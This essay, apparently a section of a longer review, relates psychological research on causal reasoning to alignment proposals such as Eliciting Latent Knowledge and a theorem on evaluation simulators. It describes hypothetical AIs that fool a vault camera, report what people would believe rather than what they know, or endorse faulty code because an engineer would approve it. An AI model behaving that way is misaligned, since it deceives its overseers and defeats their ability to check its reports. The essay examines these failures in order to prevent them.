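Suppose someone believes that children usually get their eye colour from one of their parents. A network for Bob needs variables for him and his parents, then four more for his grandparents, eight more for his great-grandparents, and so on. Wherever the list stops, the oldest people in the network have no parents in it. The belief that every parent has a parent covers people nobody has listed, while a network contains only particular people and the arrows between them.

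New objects cause a similar problem. A network for a table-tennis match has a variable for each player's strength. If a third player arrives, or the players form teams, we have to add variables and arrows. A person who understands table tennis doesn't have to relearn the game, because she already knows that any new player has some strength and that strength affects who wins.

Feedback loops require even more repetition. A cold room makes a thermostat turn on the heater, and the heater warms the room. Because a network needs separate variables for each moment of a loop, tracking the heater and the temperature every minute for a day takes 2,880 variables. The arrows repeat the same few facts, but the definition of a network doesn't require the copies to match. Engineers therefore write a template for one time step and copy it. The template is a rule for building a network, and it is closer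 to what a person knows about thermostats than the finished network is.

In all three cases, we can build a network for a particular situation, but the network leaves out the general knowledge that lets a person build it.

### Theories and programs that build networks

*Theory-Based Causal Induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes this general knowledge as an intuitive theory. A theory specifies what kinds of things exist, which causal relations between them are plausible, and how causes combine. Together these determine which networks a person considers in a given situation.

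For two blocks and a blicket detector, there are 25 possible networks without loops, but a theory in which only blocks can affect the detector leaves the four compared in section 3. With three blocks, the same theory reduces 543 networks to eight. This helps explain how children can learn from so few trials.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum compare this kind of learning to Edmond Halley's discovery about comets. In 1695, Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed very similar paths, about 76 years apart. Under Newton's physics, they could have been three comets on open paths or one comet on a closed orbit. The similar paths made one comet far more probable, although three sightings are too few for most statistical methods.

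People should need less data to learn a causal relation when they have a stronger theory. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that people typically need tens of observations to learn an unfamiliar causal relation from frequencies alone, a handful to understand a simple machine, and only one to see that a moving ball has launched another. However, they describe the problem people solve and its best solution, and make no claim about how the mind represents the theory.

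Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg (2015), in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, do make a claim about representation. They propose that concepts are functions with random steps, which people combine as a programmer combines pieces of code. Their example for eye colour works like this:

1. With probability 0.1, choose blue or brown at random.
2. Otherwise, choose one of the person's parents at random, and use this same function to find that parent's eye colour.
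3. Remember the answer, so that the person's eye colour stays the same the next time someone asks.

The function is recursive, so it applies to every ancestor without needing a list of them. If Bob has blue eyes, the function implies a probability of 0.725 that his mother does too and 0.60 that his maternal grandmother does. Goodman and colleagues acknowledge that this account of inheritance is biologically wrong, but think it may be what people intuitively believe.

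They also illustrate the idea with an experiment on table tennis that Gerstenberg and Goodman published in 2012. The program draws each player's strength from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3. In any game, a player has a 10% chance of being lazy, which halves their strength. A team's strength is the sum of its players' strengths, and the stronger team wins.

Participants saw the results of tournaments and judged how strong one player was. Across 20 patterns of results, with one or two players on a side, the program's predictions correlated with the average judgments at 0.98. In a second experiment, a commentator revealed that a player had been lazy in one game. A player who tries will beat a lazy one 93% of the time if we know nothing else about them, so a win over a lazy player is poor evidence of strength. The same program, with its concepts unchanged, predicted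 the new judgments with a correlation of 0.97.

These are impressive results for a single short program, but they don't conflict with the finding that people explain away too little. The researchers put the judgments and predictions on a standard scale before comparing them, so if someone always changed her mind by half the correct amount, her judgments would still correlate perfectly with the program's predictions.

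For any one tournament, the program also defines an ordinary causal Bayes network, with variables for strength, laziness and the result of each game. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people reason about a tournament in a way a network can't represent. The program's advantage is that it covers tournaments of any size.

### Reasoning about someone else's reasoning

Concepts such as belief raise another problem. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali in a bar after work but doesn't know which bar he will choose. She can guess from each bar's quality and distance from his office. To predict where Zoe will go, we have to include her reasoning about Ali within our own reasoning about her. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) argue that a Bayes net can't represent this kind of nested inference.

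We could work out Zoe's guesses beforehand and enter them in the network as a table of probabilities. The network would then make the right predictions, but it wouldn't contain the reasoning behind the table. If a bar closed or a third friend joined them, we would have to work out a new table outside the network.

A program can contain one inference inside another. But a general programming language can express anything a computer can calculate, so the claim that concepts are programs rules out very little. It even allows programs that make no sense as descriptions of minds. Chandra and colleagues give an example in which Zoe is almost certain to meet Ali, although she can't know where he is. The program doesn't separate what Zoe chooses from what she only has beliefs about, so her wish to meet Ali affects where he goes.

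One proposal is that a person's theory of other minds is a small programming language, with terms such as "thinks", "wants" and "chooses". Some programs can't be written in this language, and a three-year-old who doesn't understand false beliefs might have an even more limited one. These limits make the proposal easier to test, because they imply that some things are hard for people to think. So far, the case for it rests mainly on worked examples.

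### Forces and imagined collisions

A theory or program that builds networks still treats causation as a matter of what affects the probability of what. Some psychologists think that this misses part of what people mean by "cause". In *Representing Causation* (2007), Phillip Wolff proposed that people think about forces. He showed participants animations in which fans blew on a motorboat near a cone, and asked them to choose a description. Their choices depended on where the boat was already heading, which way the fans pushed it, and whether it reached the cone:

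| Description | Was the boat heading for the cone? | Did the fans push the same way? | Did it reach the cone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fans caused it to reach the cone | No | No | Yes |
| The fans helped it to reach the cone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The fans prevented it from reaching the cone | Yes | No | No |

An arrow from "fans" to "reaches the cone" doesn't distinguish causing from helping, even if we add a number for its strength. Adding a variable for the boat's original direction would separate the three cases, but we would still need a rule that matches each pattern to a word, like the one in Wolff's theory.

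*A Counterfactual Simulation Model of Causal Judgments for Physical Events* (Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people instead compare what happened with what they imagine would have happened otherwise. Participants watched pairs of clips in which ball A struck ball B and B then went through a gate. The balls moved identically in both clips, but in one, an obstacle would have stopped B if A had not struck it, and in the other, B would have gone through anyway. In the first case, participants were much more willing to say that A caused B to go through the gate.

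This is strong evidence that people consider more than the actual movements and the force of the collision. A supporter of Wolff's theory could reply that the obstacle changes B's tendency to reach the gate. But working out that tendency requires imagining where B would have gone without A, which is the comparison Gerstenberg and colleagues describe.

The result is less of a problem for causal networks. Imagining that A was absent is like an intervention, and a network can support such comparisons if it includes an exact rule for how each variable depends on its causes. But a network with only one variable for the collision and one for the gate doesn't represent the angle of impact or the position of an obstacle. To answer questions about any arrangement of balls, a person needs something more like a simulation of physics, which can produce a suitable network for each arrangement.

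### How little people have stored

If people stored detailed causal models of familiar things, they should be able to explain how those things work. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, then to write step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked and rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, and Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

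Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell little or not at all when they described the plots of films or procedures such as baking biscuits. If they had understood the devices and only had trouble putting their knowledge into words, these ratings should have fallen as they did for the devices. The illusion was strongest for causal explanations, especially of devices with many visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people can often work out how such a device functions while looking at it, and mistake this ability for knowledge they already have.

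The experiment suggests that people have a small causal network for a toilet, with few of the variables between the handle and the water, and that they fill in the rest when they need it. It doesn't show that they have no network. They know that pressing the handle releases water and that the tank then refills, which is enough to use a toilet.

### Models built for one question

Several recent theories hold that people build most of the model when a question comes up. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, note that almost anything a person knows might be relevant. Someone predicting a canoe race may need to consider the weather, an injury or a bad night's sleep. She can't calculate with everything she knows, so they propose that she picks out what seems relevant, builds a small model from it and reasons within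 that.

Their computer version of this theory uses a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to list the variables relevant to a story, including some that the story doesn't mention, and to identify which variables depend on which. The language model then writes a probabilistic program, and a standard inference method calculates the answers from that program.

Wong and colleagues compared these answers with people's judgments about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first experiment, 78 people read full descriptions of how strength and effort or accuracy affect the results. In the second, 80 people read shorter descriptions and had to work out the relations themselves. In the third, 20 people made judgments about stories to which other participants had added new facts, such as an athlete taking an energy drink or pulling a muscle.

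The programs generally matched people's answers about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. They did better overall than the same language model answering alone, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The advantage was greatest in the third experiment, where no model written in advance could have included the new facts. The language model alone tended to change its answers too much after a surprise. For example, after a single unexpected loss, it sometimes answered that the usual winner was the weaker athlete.

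This shows that the process is possible and gives human-like answers, but it is only modest evidence that people do the same thing. People's answers varied so much that it wasn't very hard to match them as well as other people did. The language model also saw example programs for the other sports, and it couldn't handle the order of events until the researchers added an example showing how. Newer language models might match people better without writing a program.

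What people look at and remember provides more direct evidence. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that people add objects to a mental model only when an imagined path is about to run into them, and later forget those they no longer need. They reanalysed experiments in which people planned routes through a maze. In two of these, most of the walls were invisible until the participant moved the mouse over them. The theory's predictions of which walls people would uncover correlated with their behaviour at 0.88 and 0.95. For a rival theory, in which people choose the most useful simplified map of the maze, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.74.

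Hiding the walls makes it hard to choose a map in advance, so these two experiments favour the just-in-time theory. When people could see the whole maze and later had to remember where the walls were, the two theories did almost equally well, at 0.95 and 0.93. In both theories, though, people plan with a model that leaves out much of what is in front of them. Mazes also suit building a model step by step, because only nearby walls matter and a person can look at the maze again, whereas someone thinking about inflation can't look around to see which variable comes next.

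A similar approach works for learning general rules from a few examples. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes people's hypotheses as "mental programs" that combine ordinary language with code. It reports that this model fitted human answers across a range of tasks better than models designed specifically for each experiment.

If these theories are right, a person may have no single network that represents what she understands about cars or the economy. When asked why her car won't start, she may build a model with a battery and a fuel pump. When asked whether to sell it, she may build one with its age, the cost of repairs and the price of a new car. Each model could be a causal Bayes network, and she could calculate with it reasonably well. She would store the material for building such models, much like the fragments that Pearl described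 in 1997.

This would also explain why people's networks seem to change with the task. People's answers differed more between the full and short descriptions in the canoe-racing stories than in the stories about other sports. Wong and colleagues suggest that people who read the short version supplied different relations between strength, effort and speed. If people build a new model for each task, that might also explain why very different causal strengths fit their judgments about category membership and their predictions of missing features.

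But appealing to models built on demand, like appealing to hidden variables, can explain any inconsistency after the fact, unless the theory predicts in advance which variables a person will include. Wong and colleagues' program does this for sports stories, because it chooses the variables from the text alone. An experimenter could also test for stored fragments by changing one. If a person learns that cold weather doesn't drain a battery after all, every model she later builds with that link should change, whether the question is about starting the car, choosing a battery or parking overnight. If only some of her answers change, she probably stores more than one version of the link.

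## Where do alignment proposals assume that people reason over a network?

When an AI knows more than the people who use it, someone has to translate its knowledge into terms they understand. Some alignment researchers picture this as translating between two networks, the AI's and the person's. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the most detailed version in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They use "latent knowledge" to mean facts that an AI relies on but that don't appear in its ordinary output.

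### A diamond and a camera

In one thought experiment, an AI protects a diamond in a vault by operating many locks, traps and other devices. Its predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos they would approve. Many of the plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one would look perfect.

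To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the trick. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people fully understand, such as those in which a weak AI runs the vault, in the hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

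To show how this could fail, they suppose that the predictor and the people each reason over a network. The predictor's network might have variables for anything from the diamond's position to the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, calculates probabilities for everything else, and outputs its prediction for the rest of the video. The human network has variables for familiar things like diamonds and robbers. A person sees the actions and the whole video, infers the other variables in her network, and uses the relevant ones to answer the question.

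An honest reporter, called the direct translator, would convert the predictor's variables into the person's. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while the person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which of these values they fall under. The human simulator instead takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and predicts what a person would conclude from them.

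Suppose, with invented figures, that a person thinks a theft has a 10% chance and tampering an independent 1% chance. She believes the camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has tampered with the camera. When she sees a diamond, she should put the probability of a theft at (0.10 × 0.01) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.01), or about 0.1%. The human simulator therefore answers that the diamond is safe. If the predictor's variables imply that a thief has used a screen to fool the camera, the direct translator sets both "theft" and "tampering" in her network to "yes" and answers that the diamond is gone.

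| What happens | Video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| Open theft | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen |
| Theft behind a screen | Diamond | Stolen | Safe |

Training can include only cases like the first two rows, because people would label cases like the third wrongly. The two reporters give the same answers in the first two rows and so get the same score, which leaves no reason to expect training to produce the honest one. Any labelling errors would favour the human simulator, because it copies them.

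### Two uses of the human network

The human network is used to describe the failure, a human simulator that answers by inference over that network. It is also used to define success, since an answer is honest if it sets the person's own variables to match the information in the predictor. These two uses require different assumptions about human psychology.

A human simulator only has to predict what people would say. For this, it is more than enough that some network matches people's answers, which is the weakest reading of the claim about networks. A reporter that also copied people's Markov violations would be a better simulator, even though no network with the stated arrows would produce its answers.

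The direct translator requires something closer to a stored network. The person must have variables that exist before anyone asks the question and that keep their meaning in unfamiliar situations, or there is nothing definite to translate into. The arrows between those variables matter less, because the direct translator gets the variables' values from the predictor rather than inferring them from the video.

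Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely what the translating functions should do, "or even why we should expect them to exist". Their intuition is that both networks make good predictions because both correspond to reality, so a translation should go from the predictor's network to reality and then from reality to the person's network. They also assume for simplicity that everyone has the same network, and have in mind some informal combination of everyone's models for cases where people understand different things.

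"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives an example in which the right translation is meant to be clear. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects, such as one that always has five live cells and moves diagonally. To answer a question about such an object, the direct translator looks for the corresponding pattern of cells. The human simulator works out which counts people would see, and then which objects they would infer from those counts.

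The people in this example assign probabilities to whole histories of objects, discard the histories that conflict with the counts, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. None of these steps uses an arrow or the Markov condition, so people's model of the objects need not be a causal network. The example still assumes that people have a probabilistic model of familiar objects and calculate with it perfectly.

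### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works no matter how the AI thinks. They look for one through a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a situation where it would fail. The situation can be unlikely, but it must be possible, and the AI must give a clearly wrong answer despite knowing better. The builder must then either show that the situation is inconsistent or propose another method.

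The human network lets the breaker describe failures precisely. For example, the builder might have one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. An operator who exploits the ninth knows about the tampering, while an observer who checks the 12th, 17th and 90th finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated the observer would score worse in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that uses the same human network more thoroughly and checks all hundred. This reporter would do well in training, but would miss any trick that depends on facts outside the network, such as unfamiliar transistor physics.

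The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people more, which would add to their network. But gradient descent, the procedure that trains the predictor, might acquire some knowledge with much less computation than any process people could follow. So the builder could search directly for the changes to the human network that would most improve people's predictions. In the worst case, the best network has no variable for a diamond, so people can't use it to answer the question they care about.

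Another approach is to penalise the human simulator for its complexity or computing time. It has to contain an entire model of a person, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favour honesty. The breaker's counterexample is a predictor whose network is so large that the dictionary is longer than the model of the person. A penalty on computing time fails similarly if inference in the human network is easy. Christiano and colleagues find this last counterexample less convincing than the others, because exact inference in a realistic human network would be intractable. There may therefore be some hard questions on which simulating a person takes more computation than translating.

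These counterexamples depend on what the human network leaves out, how large it is, and how quickly a reporter can calculate with it, not on whether people treat two effects of a known cause as independent.

Christiano and colleagues write that "in reality a human model of the world is not a Bayes net". They use Bayes nets because these seem a plausible way of reasoning about some parts of the world some of the time, and because simple cases make it easy to see what an AI would do. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the Bayes net as one of several test cases and says the training methods don't rely on it. In another test case, the reasoner deduces conclusions from premises that a neural network has generated.

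### A commenter's doubts

In the comments under the report's announcement, a reader asked why the human network was even close to a reasonable model of people. A co-author replied that people don't reason with Bayes networks, but that beings who did could exist, and an alignment method shouldn't fail for them. The co-author also thought that human reasoning probably includes something like inference on a network, and didn't see how the other, messier parts would make the problem easier.

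The reader objected that a method for the worst case should work in every case, and one that works only for people who reason over networks does not. If real people are no easier to deal with than these imagined people, the network may not be the worst case.

The reader and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" were partly answering different questions. One is whether a builder can defend a failed method by pointing out that people don't have networks. The builder can't do this under the rules of the game, because the method was supposed to work in every possible case, so a single exception refutes it. This rule would be less persuasive to someone who only wants a method that works for actual people. But the human simulator is a problem for that person too, because it requires only that an AI can predict people's answers from what those people see.

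The authors didn't claim that a method that worked for people with networks would also work for real people. If a builder found such a method, the breaker could propose people who think in some other way, and the game would continue. One author thought it very plausible that this would produce a new counterexample, but still expected a method that worked for networks to work for a very broad range of human models. The same author pointed out that builders may also use abilities the network leaves out. Some of the report's own methods do this, for instance by having people run experiments.

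The report's main evidence for this optimism is that much the same counterexamples applied when several other simple models of reasoning were tried. This is good evidence that the failures are general, but much weaker evidence that the successes are, since methods can fail for the same reason and still need different repairs. The reader accepted the explanation of the game but remained a little wary of how much the report included about concepts in a human network.

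### A theorem about feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are causal Bayes networks with additional nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score it receives. In one example, an AI says whether a piece of code is correct and an engineer evaluates the answer.

Their definitions separate several things that the informal discussion runs together:

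- An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable in question. It is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model. A football referee who relies on a good linesman's rare mistake is honest but not truthful.
- An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations if it chooses the best possible policy in each of them, as measured by its score.
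- The evaluator is a single node, E, whose verdict depends on what the evaluator can observe. The agent scores 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 if it doesn't.
- An evaluation simulator always gives the answer that the evaluator believes. The human simulator is the special case in which the evaluator is a person.

The theorem states that a training method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but would make some elsewhere, and if the method might produce any agent that is robustly capable in training.

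The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator's verdict. As long as the evaluator is right, the same answers are best for both goals, so an agent that always pursues the second gets a perfect score in training. Later it meets code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer. The agent's own model implies that the code is faulty, but it answers "correct" because the engineer would. An indifferent method has no reason to avoid this agent. (If the evaluator's mistakes already occur in training and the agent can predict them, a second theorem shows that every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.)

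The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, and the paper's title is stronger than its result. A training method might not be indifferent if it examined the AI's internal computation, or if it happened to favour simple agents and the honest ones were simpler. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that aren't indifferent, which include most of the penalties that Christiano and colleagues discuss. It does show that good feedback on answers can't guarantee honesty unless something else makes training favour an honest agent.

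The proof does not require the evaluator to reason over a network. It uses only the fact that the evaluator's verdicts are right in training and wrong somewhere else, so it would apply equally well to an engineer who imagined a few test cases or followed a rule of thumb. Friedl and colleagues do describe the verdict as the best guess of someone with a correct model of the world, but they admit that this is too optimistic.

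The theorem assumes that the AI and its developers share the same list of variables, and that every question is about one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the problem of translating between different concepts, and they ask what it would even mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model. Their result therefore supports the pessimistic half of the 2021 report without assuming that people reason over a network. It leaves open how to define an honest answer, which is the half of the report that needs that assumption.

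### Values that depend on hidden variables

John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem*, which Christiano and colleagues cite, describes a similar difficulty in learning human values. An AI might try to learn a person's preferences by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. If the pictures don't draw her attention to the genocide, she will rank that world about the same as one without a genocide, although she would much prefer the world without one.

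Her ranking depends on what she sees, even though she cares about what is actually happening. Wentworth concludes that human values are functions of latent variables in people's models of the world. *The pointers problem distilled* explains that an AI that learned from rankings alone would optimise people's estimates of their values. Like the human simulator, such an AI would go by what people believe is happening, so it would have no reason to prevent suffering that nobody could see.

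In the formal version, the person has a causal network and prefers actions with higher expected utility, where utility depends on latent variables in the network. The AI has a different and better model. To pursue her goals, it has to find out which function of its own variables, if any, corresponds to each of hers. She may never have estimated a given variable, because people work out only what they need. Her observations may also not be enough to determine it.

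Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same problem as theirs. One of their examples shows how a concept can lack an exact counterpart. Suppose people believe that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes flu, while their AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should probably tell them that miasma was present, since something real makes people in the same place fall ill together. But if a terrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list, that answer would be wrong, even though the pattern of illness looked the same.

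They wouldn't count a mistake about miasma as a failure, because they only require correct answers to questions that are already clear. They hope this is enough for safety, since an AI that kept people safe would give them time to settle harder questions. An AI that acted directly on people's values couldn't put these questions off so easily, because people may care about things that are as poorly defined as miasma.

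The genocide example shows that people care about things they don't observe, and it is convincing without any theory of how people think. The network assumption is the further claim that each of these things is a variable in a model the person already has. Weakening the assumptions about the person's preferences doesn't remove this claim. If she can't rank some worlds against each other, we can represent her preferences as a set of complete rankings, but each ranking still depends on her latent variables.

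### Concepts that two models share

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions under which one reasoner's latent variable is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another's model. They imagine two Bayesian reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each latent variable must satisfy mediation, meaning it screens off X₁ from X₂, as a common cause screens off its effects from each other.

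A latent variable is "natural" if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning we can work out its value from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated parts of the gas have the same temperature, so we can work it out from either part. Once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about one part from the detailed state of the other.

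The main theorem is that Alice can be sure her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The proof is short in both directions:

1. Suppose Alice's variable is natural. Once we know the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything calculated from X₁ is independent of anything calculated from X₂. We can calculate Alice's variable from either, so it must be independent of itself. This is possible only if it has a single value, which means that Bob's variable determines it.
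2. Suppose Alice has the guarantee. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once we know X₁. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well, which is redundancy.

The result also holds approximately. Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. The two batches have the same majority result about 98% of the time, so we can nearly always infer it from either batch. Given the coin's bias, the batches are independent, so the theorem implies that the bias nearly determines the majority result.

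Many pairs of observations have no natural latent variable. In the earlier example, a party screens off wine from insomnia, but learning that the person drank wine raises the probability of a party only to 63%. No other latent variable would be exactly natural either, because every combination of wine and insomnia sometimes occurs. The only variable we could always work out from either one is therefore a constant, which can't explain why they are related.

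The party would come close to being natural if it left more traces. If it produced 21 independent signs, each as reliable as the wine, a guess based on the majority would be wrong on only about one evening in a thousand. With two such sets of signs as the observations, either set would show almost conclusively whether there had been a party. The theorem is therefore more promising for things that leave plenty of evidence, such as solid objects, than for the causes in psychologists' three-variable experiments.

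Wentworth and Lorell write their conditions as Bayes networks, but the arrows only express which variables are independent, and the theorems don't involve interventions. To translate a human concept into an AI's terms, we can let the person be Alice and the AI be Bob. The first half of the proof then uses mediation only for the AI's variable. So a person who expects two effects to go together even when she knows their cause could still have a concept that the AI's model is certain to contain, as long as she could recognise it from either observation alone.

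The requirement that both reasoners make the same predictions is harder to meet, because people want an AI's knowledge mainly when it predicts better than they do. Wentworth and Lorell weaken this requirement by asking for agreement only about the two observations in question. The approximate version is also limited because it averages error over all situations. A camera and a pressure sensor under the diamond would nearly always agree about whether it was there, so the diamond's presence might count as approximately natural. But they would disagree when a thief had tampered with one of them, and a translation could be wrong in all of those cases while its average error remained tiny.

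## What should change in these proposals if the assumption is false?

Christiano and colleagues treat an honest answer as one that sets the variables in a person's network to match what the AI knows. If people don't reason over a network in this way, what has to change depends on what they do instead. They may have the network but calculate badly on it, have a larger network, be unsure which network is right, or build a new model for each question. Christiano and colleagues don't go through these possibilities one by one, so the conclusions here are inferences from their argument and from experiments on people.

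### A good network and bad arithmetic

Suppose people have the right network for interest rates, trade deficits and savings, but imagine only a few possible economies before they answer. The honest answer still uses the same variables. The direct translator reads the state of the economy from the predictor, so it doesn't need to reproduce the person's arithmetic. If the predictor is uncertain about the deficit, the honest answer is the predictor's probability, even if the person would have given a different number.

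If the assumption is false, a reporter trained on human labels learns both what people believe and the mistakes they make in working out the consequences. One of the breaker's bad reporters does the best inference it can on the human network. If the labels contain calculation errors, a reporter that copies those errors will score better than both this one and the direct translator. This strengthens the breaker's case, because training then favours a human simulator instead of merely failing to rule it out.

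The case for penalising the reporter's computing time gets weaker. It relied on exact inference in the human network being slow, but if a person answers after imagining a dozen cases, the reporter can simulate her with little computation. The penalty would then help only where people had produced better labels than quick reasoning allows, for instance by working on one question for days.

### A larger or uncertain network

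In the earlier example of a virus with two strains, a doctor who finds a rash puts the probability of a cough at 0.78, while a network that omits the strain implies 0.75. Suppose an AI has sequenced the virus and knows that this patient has the weak strain, which causes a cough 60% of the time, so its honest answer is 0.60. Developers who assumed the smaller network would treat the doctor's 0.78 as a Markov violation and correct it to 0.75. This would discard what she knows about the strains and still give the wrong answer for this patient.

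Here the reporter correctly learns from the labels that the two symptoms go together, and to answer honestly it has to specify the strain as well as the virus. This is harder if the doctor has no word for the strain and only senses that some cases are worse than others. The AI might then have to tell her that this is a mild form of the disease and explain what it means by that.

Doubts about arrows matter less than doubts about variables. If a person suspects that the experimenter's arrows don't exist, her variables are the same either way, so the direct translator can set their values without deciding which network is right. But if she half believes in miasma, one of her hypotheses contains a variable that the other lacks. An AI could still give her the part of the answer that both hypotheses share, such as that something at the party made the guests ill.

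The breaker's arguments all survive in this case, since they put no limit on the size of the human network.

### No standing network

If people build their models on demand, someone may think about thieves and doors when asked whether the diamond is in the vault, but about lenses and software when asked whether to trust the camera. A human simulator only has to predict her answers, so it is as well defined as before, and it learns from the labels how people respond to questions worded in particular ways. The direct translator is no longer well defined, because there are no variables to translate into until someone asks a question.

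One substitute is the model the person would build for the question as worded, but then the answer depends on the wording. Another is the model she would build after the AI told her the relevant facts. That should give better answers, but the AI would choose the facts, and a different choice might lead her to a different model.

The choice between these substitutes hardly matters for the diamond. Any model a person builds of a theft will include the diamond's location, and "location" will mean the same thing in each model. The choice matters much more for questions such as whether a policy has made people better off, where two reasonable models could lead to opposite answers. Wentworth's proposal, which treats human values as functions of variables in a person's model, therefore loses more support than the vault example does. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues is unaffected, because its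 proof uses only the evaluator's verdicts.

### Why failures carry over and successes don't

Even if nobody calculates perfectly on a small network, such a person could exist, so the breaker's counterexamples still refute any claim that a method works in every case.

A method's success on networks doesn't carry over to people in the same way. Suppose a builder proposes to learn the human network from people's answers by drawing a link wherever two variables stay related after taking the others into account. With ideal reasoners, this would find all the right links. With the New York students, it would wrongly link retirement savings to the trade deficit, and in Rehder's five-variable network, it would join even the most distant variables.

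Christiano and colleagues expect their arguments to apply immediately to richer probabilistic models, but say the extension to non-Bayesian models is less obvious. They doubt that a messier AI would be easier to make honest, though they allow that the messiness might delay the problem. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works until the predictor's network has a billion parameters. With a realistic AI, the same method might work until there are a trillion parameters, because most of them wouldn't belong to a single model of the world.

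### Ten thousand slightly wrong labels

We can estimate how strongly people's errors would push training towards a human simulator. Suppose the correct probability of one effect of a known cause is 0.75, and the AI knows nothing more about that effect. People say 0.80 when another effect of the same cause is present and 0.70 when it is absent, and the two cases are equally common. A standard score for a reporter's answer q against a person's answer p is the log loss, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), where lower is better.

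| Person's answer | Loss from copying it | Loss from answering 0.75 | Advantage of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.5004 | 0.5074 | 0.0070 |
| 0.70 | 0.6109 | 0.6173 | 0.0064 |

The average advantage is about 0.0067 nats per question, which adds up to 67 nats, or about 97 bits, over 10,000 questions. If a training method trades accuracy against simplicity bit for bit, it could select a reporter that copied the error even if that reporter took up to about 97 more bits to describe than the honest one.

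Ninety-seven bits is about twelve characters of text, far too little to describe a model of a person. If the direct translator is much simpler than the human simulator, an error of this size across 10,000 labels wouldn't reverse the preference for the translator. But the simulator's advantage grows in proportion to the number of questions, and reaches 9.7 million bits after a billion. It also grows roughly with the square of the error, so an error of 20 points instead of 10 would make the advantage about four times as large.

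Translating honestly and then adding five points whenever another effect was present may be an easier way for a reporter to gain those 97 bits than simulating a person. It would still report that the diamond was gone. But people make many kinds of error, and each needs its own correction. The danger is that, beyond some number of corrections, a single model of a person becomes the shorter description.

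Training on labels from observed outcomes would instead favor answering 0.75, which would score about 0.0068 nats per question better than copying people. If half of the labels came from people and half from outcomes, a reporter that copied half of people's error would score better than either of those strategies.

Christiano and colleagues discuss mistaken labels in an appendix on data errors, but don't quantify this kind of mistake. Some researchers see such mistakes as the main obstacle to honesty, they note, but they disagree because training could produce a human simulator even from perfect labels. They also argue that a method that favoured the honest reporter with perfect labels would tolerate a small amount of error. The 97 bits roughly measure how much tolerance Markov violations would require.

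The appendix suggests several ways to reduce the problem:

- Penalise an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative.
- Train an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken, so that people label only the cases they remain sure of.
- Use methods that learn from fewer examples. If 10,000 are enough, training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000, whereas a billion examples without a mistake would require a rate of about one in a billion.
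- Find the few examples that most affect whether training produces the honest reporter, then check them again or discard them.

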